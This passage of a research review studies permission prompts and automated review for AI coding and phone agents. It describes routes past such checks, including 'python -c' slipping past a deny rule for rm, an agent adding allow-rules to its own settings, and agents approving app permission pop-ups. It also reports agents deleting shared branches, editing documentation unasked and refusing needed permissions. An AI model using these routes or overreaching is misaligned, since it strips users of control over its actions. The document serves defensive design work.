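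Bypass mode also appears often in accounts of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and 31 involved a prompt that had not shown what the command would do to the files. These counts do not show that bypass mode is riskier per action, because nobody knows how many actions ran without trouble in each mode.

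### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for an interpreter, such as `python:*`, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of active users had a rule this broad.

The rule `python:*` approves every command that starts with `python`, which is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. If a programmer saves this rule after approving `python test.py` to run some tests, the agent can then delete a folder without prompting the programmer by running `python -c` followed by code that deletes it. A deny rule for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not apply because the command starts with a different word. In the case from Anthropic's log, a short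 Python program could have deleted the branches from the shared server in the same way.

Programming agents often write small scripts for routine jobs, and a mistake in one of them can do the same damage as a deliberate attempt to evade the rules. Unlike bypass mode, the Python rule leaves other prompts in place, so the programmer may believe they still see everything important.

When a user turns on automated review, Claude Code suspends such rules, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic says Claude Code also suspends rules for other interpreters and for package managers' run commands, but that any such list will be incomplete. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

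People may choose broad rules partly because the prompt offers nothing narrower. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The study tested ConLeash, which lets people approve a tool within set limits. Participants granted limited permissions 46.3% of the time with ConLeash and 13.3% of the time with the ordinary prompts. Their saved approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls. The sample is very small, but a narrow rule that people accept could keep more of the dangerous actions under review than a choice between "once" and "always".

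Outside programming, people seem more reluctant to give up prompts. When Yan asked people without a software background to set rules for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They still blocked only 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for people who judged every action, although the comparison is weaker because Yan assigned some of the rule-writing group later and not at random. Of the rule-writing group's 245 overreach actions, 199 reached a person, who refused only 66 of them, a catch rate of 33%. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through, so most of the unblocked overreach was due to the low catch rate.

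### Fatigue, deadlines and trust

Salerno and colleagues interviewed and surveyed practitioners, who gave several reasons for checking less. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another said that, with three hours to deliver something, they read none of the agent's work. A third sometimes went straight to bypass mode and, when overseeing the agent, would "just hope it does the right thing".

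Of those surveyed, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time. When asked how they oversaw the agent's work, 40.2% said they let it run with little active monitoring, 52.3% said they checked the result at the end, and 50.5% said they set limits in advance. People could choose several answers. Another 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted to decide each time.

Making prompts quicker could help with fatigue and deadlines, but it probably wouldn't stop people from turning them off because they trust the agent. In the survey, 31.8% watched the agent less closely once it had proved reliable, and 82.2% were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of this is sensible, since a mistake in an isolated environment does less harm. But one interviewee who found individual requests easy to understand no longer knew what the agent was doing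 once permissions were bypassed. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and changed the project's documentation.

Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and relied on self-reports without inspecting anyone's settings. Their study therefore helps to explain why people turn prompts off, but it does not provide a rate to use in the model.

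### Firefox users who removed the install delay

Firefox's dialog for installing extensions kept its install button inactive for two seconds so that users couldn't be tricked into clicking it. A user complained about the inactive button in a 2008 Mozilla bug report, *Reduce security dialog delay to 1 second*. Someone replied with an explanation of the delay's purpose and named a hidden setting that would reduce it to zero. The user answered that this solved the problem and suggested half a second as the default.

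One commenter was unhappy that people were looking for the setting, because most who found it set the delay to zero and made themselves insecure. The discussion also revealed that Mozilla had picked two seconds "more or less arbitrarily". Yet the developer who decided to keep the delay said one reason was that sophisticated, impatient users "have a way out". The setting had made it easier to leave the delay unchanged for everyone else. Bypass mode could likewise make it easier for an agent's developers to leave poor prompts unchanged, because the users most likely to complain about them can turn them off.

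Some extensions made the delay even easier to remove. Mozilla's *Remove countdown from add-on install dialog* names two, MR Tech Toolkit and Nightly Tester Tools. One commenter wanted Mozilla's site to drop any extension that offered this without explaining the risk. The dialog still appeared without the delay, so people might not have noticed the change. But one commenter argued that the confirmation then no longer protected anyone during an attack, though it still interrupted them the rest of the time.

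The same discussion included a proposal to let people install extensions from Mozilla's own site without a security prompt, partly so that fewer would be tempted to remove the delay. Neither bug report includes a count of the people who set the delay to zero, so this example of how people can turn off friction isn't evidence of how often they do.

### Windows User Account Control

In Windows Vista, User Account Control required users' approval before a program could change the system, for instance by installing software. The magazine *Maximum PC* wrote that most users turned it off almost immediately. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) disputes this with data from 9 million sessions in late 2007. The feature was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%.

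The prompts were also becoming less common. *User Account Control*, a post by Microsoft vice president Fathi, reported that the number of programs and tasks that triggered them fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008, as developers changed software that had asked for more access than it needed. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%, partly because people install less software as a computer gets older. Fewer prompts may have persuaded more people to leave the feature on, but later buyers of Vista may also have been less inclined to change its settings.

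People did not become more selective when Vista showed them fewer prompts. They approved 89% of prompts in the original version and 91% after the first major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. When Microsoft tested new designs that showed where a file came from and asked a clearer question, 83% could.

Vista's 12% is about half the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode. Vista users had less reason to turn the prompts off, because half or more of their sessions had none. The setting was also hard to find, as Fathi admitted. Claude Code users can choose bypass mode when they start the program, and they may face dozens of prompts a day. The two products differ in too many ways to say how much each factor matters.

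DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a test of two levels of prompting that Microsoft ran before it released Windows 7. Half of the participants saw a prompt for every system change, and half saw one only when a program tried to make a change. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. The chance of that was about 15% with the full setting and 4% with the reduced one. Malware infections did not differ meaningfully between the groups, but the post gives no group sizes or infection rates, so the test may have been too small to detect a difference. The post also does not report how many people in each group turned UAC off.

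Windows 7 defaulted to a setting with fewer prompts. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four notification levels, whereas Vista had offered only the equivalent of "always notify" and "never notify". People annoyed by the prompts could now reduce them without turning them off entirely.

Commenters on DeVaan's post objected that, under the new default, a program could change the User Account Control setting without a prompt. Malicious software could then turn the protection off. An agent that can edit its own settings file could do something similar by adding an allow-rule for itself. Any change to the permission mode or the saved rules should therefore need a person's approval, and no allow-rule should be able to waive that requirement.

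### Agents that answer permission pop-ups

A person can also drop out of the approval process without changing any setting. An agent that operates a phone by tapping the screen may encounter the pop-ups in which Android asks whether an app can use the microphone or read the contacts. Unlike permission prompts for the agent, these pop-ups control what apps can do, but both rely on a person to answer.

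*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how four models respond to permission pop-ups. The researchers gave each model 67 tasks in five apps and inserted an artificial pop-up at the third step. They ran each task four times, once with a permission the task needed and three times with one it did not. For example, while an agent is setting an alarm, the clock app might request microphone access to let the user stop alarms by voice. The alarm works without it, so the agent should refuse or ask the user.

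The researchers also tried two additions to the agent's instructions: a reminder to ask whether the current task required the permission, and a four-step checklist that ended with denying anything not strictly necessary. Each cell gives the share of needed permissions granted, then the share of unneeded ones.

| Model | Original instructions | With reminder | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68%, 26% | 35%, 3% | 16%, 0% |
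| Doubao | 74%, 27% | 68%, 16% | 28%, 1% |
| Qwen | 96%, 56% | 93%, 18% | 53%, 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100%, 69% | 94%, 23% | 32%, 0% |

The checklist almost eliminated unneeded grants, but it made every model refuse many permissions the task needed. The reminder worked much better for Gemini and Qwen, which became more selective while still granting nearly all needed permissions.

The models' answers also depended heavily on the task. In one test, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. The models granted this request in 6 of 41 trials while playing music, but in 43 of 56 while working in the calendar. They seem to have been more willing to trust the app they were using, even when its stated reason made no sense for a calendar. The pop-ups were artificial, and newer models from OpenAI and Google may do better.

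Friction designed for people would not help, because an agent can wait or retype a name without getting tired. The phone would also record the agent's approval as a person's, so the share of requests that people reviewed would look higher than it was. The agent must not be able to operate the dialog. User Account Control is a precedent because Windows could show its prompts on a separate desktop, where other programs could not click them. The researchers similarly suggest separating the agent's task from the decision to grant permissions, but they did not test such a system.

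### What a trial has to record

A trial of a new prompt should randomly assign people to designs for several weeks and let them change their settings as usual. It should plant dangerous actions in the agent's tool calls and cancel them before they run. Anthropic's vendor changed the text of a prompt instead, which cannot test people in bypass mode because they see no prompt. If a person's settings would have let a planted action run, the trial should count it as missed. The results should also include everyone who leaves the trial.

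| What to record | Useful detail |
|---|---|
| Disabling | When each person turned prompts off, after how many prompts, and what replaced them |
| Broad rules | Which of a fixed list of dangerous commands each person's saved rules would allow |
| Abandonment | Tasks that people dropped, finished by hand or moved to another tool |
| Time | Time spent answering prompts, writing rules and repairing the effects of wrong answers |

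The trial should test everyone's allow-rules against the same list of commands rather than only count the rules, because someone with twenty narrow rules may be better protected than someone with a single rule for Python. It should also record how many actions each approval covers, in case people start bundling commands into scripts.

Setting standing rules can take up much of the time they save. In Yan's study, the rules cut prompts by 39%, but average total time, including setting the rules, fell only from 142 to 129 seconds, a difference within the margin of error. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use because people set the rules only once. A trial lasting weeks could test this.

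Such a trial would need about 1,250 people for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the use of bypass mode from 25% to 30%. A company whose agent has many users could recruit that many, and would already log much of the data it needs.

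## Keeping friction for the few actions that need it

People might put up with a prompt that takes half a minute to answer if they saw it five times a day, but not two hundred times. To reduce the number of prompts, a tool can run actions that can do little harm, block those that nobody should approve, and ask a person about the rest. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends this approach and warns that sorting actions into these categories is the hard part. If the categories are too coarse, the tool stops safe actions, and if they are too fine, someone has to keep maintaining them.

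### Reversibility, reach and fit

Whether an action needs friction depends mostly on its reversibility, reach and fit. Reversibility is whether someone can undo it. Reach is how far its effects extend beyond the user's own work, for instance to colleagues, customers or the public. Fit is whether the user asked for it. Running a project's tests raises no concern on any of the three. In the case from Anthropic's log, deleting branches from a shared server was hard to undo, affected colleagues and may not have been what the user meant.

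*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that decides which agent actions need approval mainly by how far their effects reach. By default, agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because doing so could change their own permissions. Submitting a job always needs approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

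The agent should not decide for itself which actions need friction. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models pairs of short scenarios that differed in one feature, such as whether a deleted file went to the trash or was permanently erased. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not asked for the action, and 17 to 63 points less often, depending on the model, when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. Each feature appeared in only three kinds of situation, so these figures may not hold in others.

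The models also asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action; for one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But when a written policy determined the answer, the three models that Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time. Explicit rules, enforced by the program around the model, are therefore a safer way to decide when to ask.

Some engineers already want a prompt before an agent takes an action that affects other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use automated review. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses it for all coding but personally checks code reviews before they go to colleagues. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto turns it off and checks every call by hand when working on production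 systems. Anthropic chose these success stories, but they show where experienced users still want a prompt.

A command's text may not show whether it is safe to run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files in one project but could delete the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests on 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroyed files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool. It can't undo a sent email, however, so actions that have effects outside the machine need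 another check.

### How automated review works

Anthropic sends an action to the reviewing model only if simpler checks do not settle it:

1. Deny rules block the action and ask rules send it to a person.
2. Read-only tools run, as do commands that a narrow allow-rule covers.
3. File edits inside the project run, because version control can usually undo them.
4. For anything else, the model makes a quick yes-or-no judgment and leans toward blocking.
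5. If the quick judgment is to block, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning through the block rules, the exceptions and what the user authorized.
6. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the model to approve an action, and instructions planted in a document do not reach the model directly. However, the model may not have the source of a detail the agent uses. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the model cannot determine whether the job belongs to the user or a colleague.

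After repeated blocks, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no one is available to ask. This fallback makes sense, but it is risky because the agent has just attempted several actions that the reviewing model classified as dangerous, and the person has become used to seeing no prompts. The first prompt after the fallback should therefore list the blocked actions instead of looking like a routine request.

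The published error rates come mostly from the companies that make the tools. The last two rows show the rates for Codex's automated review from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

| What the reviewing model judged | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real cases of overreach by Claude Code | 17% missed |
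| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic's repairs | 7% missed, down from 12% |
| Artificial cases of overreach by Codex | 9.7% missed |
| Artificial cases of Codex following planted instructions | 0.7% missed |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

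Automated review removes nearly all approval prompts. In an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Under manual approval, users would have had to review all 720. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for users, advises widening the sandbox slightly when too many routine actions need review, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder. That is safer than teaching the reviewing model to approve such requests.

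### Actions outside an unstated limit

An independent test found much higher miss rates when users had not said what the agent was allowed to touch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three programming agents on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files. An agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewing model approved.

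The researchers then added one statement to each request describing the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the same reviewers judge the actions again.

| Agent | Forbidden actions approved, original request | With the limits stated | Allowed actions blocked, original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
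| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures come from repeat judgments. During the original runs, the reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of forbidden actions. Most of the errors came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool output. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

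The statements came from the answer key, so they were complete, and users' own instructions rarely are. The tasks were also more ambiguous than most everyday requests. Still, the results suggest that one question at the start of a task could replace several prompts later. If the agent in Anthropic's log had first asked "Only on your machine, or on the shared server too?", the user could easily have answered while still thinking about the task. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often an agent would need to ask such questions.

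### From an option to a default

OpenAI released automated review for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic first offered its version as a research preview on its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and made it Claude Code's default in August. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. Scripted runs of Claude Code still start with manual approval, as do sessions in organizations that have set it up to comply with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

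Anthropic supported the change with data from real use as well as its experiment with paid testers. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

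### Approving a plan instead of each step

Interfaces can also reduce prompts by asking people to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes one research system that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial programming agent, prompts the user once about the plan and again about the finished code.

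Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. This does not prove that they review plans better, because they can reject a plan simply to revise it, whereas they usually reject a command because something is wrong. According to Anthropic, the refusal option for a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. Someone who likes a plan but wants a different file name would choose this option.

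The rates also don't show how many plans or commands people should have rejected. If 40% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands were bad, perfect reviewers would produce almost the same figures, but people rejecting plans and commands at random could too. To find out which of these real reviewers resemble more, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how often people object to it.

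A plan can also leave out the decisive detail. "Delete branches with no activity for six months" sounds reasonable but omits the shared server. An agent may also encounter planted instructions after the person has approved the plan. Plan approval therefore works better for checking the agent's general approach than for authorizing irreversible steps, which still need a separate check.

### Rules that people write in advance

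People could also set permissions before the agent starts. In Yan's August 2026 study, the group that wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of overreach than people who judged every action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Because 81.4% of the rules were "ask", people still had to make most of the decisions themselves, and they then approved more of the actions. The table shows five of the seven overreach actions.

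| Overreach action | Approved by people who judged everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

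Part of the gap arises because people who chose "never" did not see the prompt, so those who did see it were a more permissive group. That cannot explain the whole gap, because only four people had a rule other than "ask" for spending money. Even if all four had refused the lounge pass, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 32% of those who judged everything. Chance differences between the groups could also contribute, but the difference in blocking was 25 points among the people whom Yan assigned at random.

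It is unclear why writing rules made people more permissive. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the danger, or took a prompt as a sign that their rules were working. They also found it hard to commit to a rule. Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have stopped all of it without blocking anything legitimate, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". This was reasonable, since they didn't know what requests would come.

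Yan suggests showing people examples of the actions a rule would cover before they save it. For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown, after which the action runs unless the person cancels it. Neither idea has been tested yet, but both would make the consequences of a rule easier to see than the word "ask" does.

### Limited approvals and predicted choices

ConLeash, the research system in *Options, Not Clicks*, builds rules from approvals instead of requiring them in advance. It describes each request by what the agent would read, where the data would go, how sensitive the data is and what the action would change. When an agent tries to search a sales folder, the person can allow all future searches in that folder. Later searches there run without a prompt, but an attempt to search the whole home folder or delete something triggers a new prompt.

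The study's 16 participants saved approvals about 3.5 times as often with ConLeash as with ordinary prompts. They also wrote their own prohibitions in plain language. ConLeash enforced 45 of 48 correctly, but vague ones such as "don't touch my photos" failed.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions with 1,435 tool calls. ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went beyond what the person had already allowed, while Claude Code's automated review stopped only 6. The automated review looks for harm, and many of the calls it let through may have been harmless. Narrow approvals could, however, produce too many prompts. The sessions averaged nearly six calls beyond what the person had allowed, and people would soon tire of a detailed prompt for each one.

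A tool could go further and predict what the person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an agent share in imagined situations. A model trained on these answers predicted 85.1% of choices correctly, and accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions. When the model had none of a person's earlier answers, accuracy was 66.9%. The study covered access to data, not deleting files or spending money.

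Accuracy is a poor way to judge a program that predicts approvals when people approve almost everything. A program that always predicted "yes" would be right for about 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and would stop nothing. Predictions also reproduce users' habits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a tool could learn to approve web searches after the user has always approved them. That is reasonable, but a tool that learned this way from tired users would also learn to approve dangerous commands. Predictions are therefore safer for deciding which harmless prompts to skip than for approving actions that could cause severe harm.

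### Illustration: the time that fewer prompts save

The table applies the median decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured, for short descriptions and for consequence statements, to two invented working days.

| Working day | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 200 short prompts | 200 × 16.3 s | 54 minutes |
| 5 detailed prompts | 5 × 33.2 s | 2 minutes 46 seconds |

Even adding a 16-second retyping step to each of the five prompts on the second day, about the time it took in the 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, would bring the total to just over four minutes. People would probably rush through 200 prompts in much less than 54 minutes, so the time saved would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the other 195 actions don't need a person, which depends on how well the tool sorts them.

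### Illustration: letting people override a block

Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. A reviewing model that blocks 89 of them, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, lets 11 run. Suppose the tool also shows a person each blocked action and lets them run it anyway. If people approve 24.2% of these, the rate for unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' best interface, another 22 run. That makes about 33 in total, three times as many as without the override.

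The two rates come from studies of different people and actions, so the result shows how an override could undo much of the protection but is not a forecast. People who see that the tool has blocked an action may be more careful than Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who received no verdict. But repeated false alarms could make people less careful. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With the same 89% catch rate and Anthropic's 0.4% rate of false blocks, the tool would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 safe ones, and people would learn that about four in five blocks are mistakes.

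An override is useful when it lets legitimate work continue after a block, but the agent can often continue by finding another route, as Codex did in 4 of 7 cases. Otherwise, the tool could ask the user to name the target in a new instruction, such as "delete the branch `old-login` from the shared server", and send the action through review again. Users who can't say what the target should be would be less likely to approve the action. Anthropic is stricter about sending code or secrets outside. The reviewing model can never approve that, so the user has to leave automated review or run the command personally.

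People add protection if they can refuse actions the reviewing model allowed. If all 11 missed actions reached a person who approved 24.2% of them, about 3 would run. But Anthropic's testers approved 110 of the 116 commands the model missed, and at that rate about 10 of the 11 would run. The benefit of a second check therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt makes the danger clear.

### How much friction for each consequence

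These results suggest adding more friction to actions with more serious consequences. Experiments support parts of the scheme below, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Consequence | Example | What the tool does | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, affects only the project, fits the request | Editing a file under version control | Runs it and keeps a log | Nothing directly, though several tools do this | That few harmful actions slip through |
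| Unclear, or limited harm | Running an unfamiliar script | Uses automated review, after a trial run in a sandbox if possible | Both the review and the trial run, in experiments without a person deciding | How well they work together |
| Hard to undo, or affects other people | Emailing a client | Asks, with the exact details, a consequence statement and a delay of 0.5 to 1 second before any answer counts | The statement, on 80 volunteers; similar delays, on mouse clicks | That the benefit lasts for months |
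| Severe and permanent | Deleting a company database, or making a large payment to a new recipient | Asks in a dialog that looks different, and makes the person type the decisive value | Distinct dialogs and retyping, with other kinds of request | That they help people judge an agent's actions |
| Forbidden | Sending passwords to an unknown server | Blocks it and offers no approve button | Blocking by automated review | That removing the override prevents more harm than it causes |

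An action belongs in the row that matches its worst property. For example, emailing a client takes a one-line command inside an approved tool, but nobody can take the email back. If the program can't work out what an action would do, it should treat the action as more serious than it looks. An action that fits the user's request poorly should also move down the table. If the user's instructions leave the limits open, the program should ask about them before the agent starts.

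In the branch case, the program would ask the user for approval because the command affects a shared server that the user never mentioned. If the command would also destroy the only copy of someone's work, the user would have to type "shared server" before the command could run.

The email to the auditor in Hossain and colleagues' example would be harder to assign to a tier, because only the attachment's history shows that the email belongs in a higher one. Until a tool can track that history, its prompt should state that the attachment's contents are unknown and let the user open the file.

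The tool's makers also need to watch how many prompts reach each person. If the number rises from five a day to fifty, shortening the consequence statements would save time but remove the information people need. The makers would do better to find out which routine actions cause the prompts and give the agent a narrow permission for them, such as access to one more folder.
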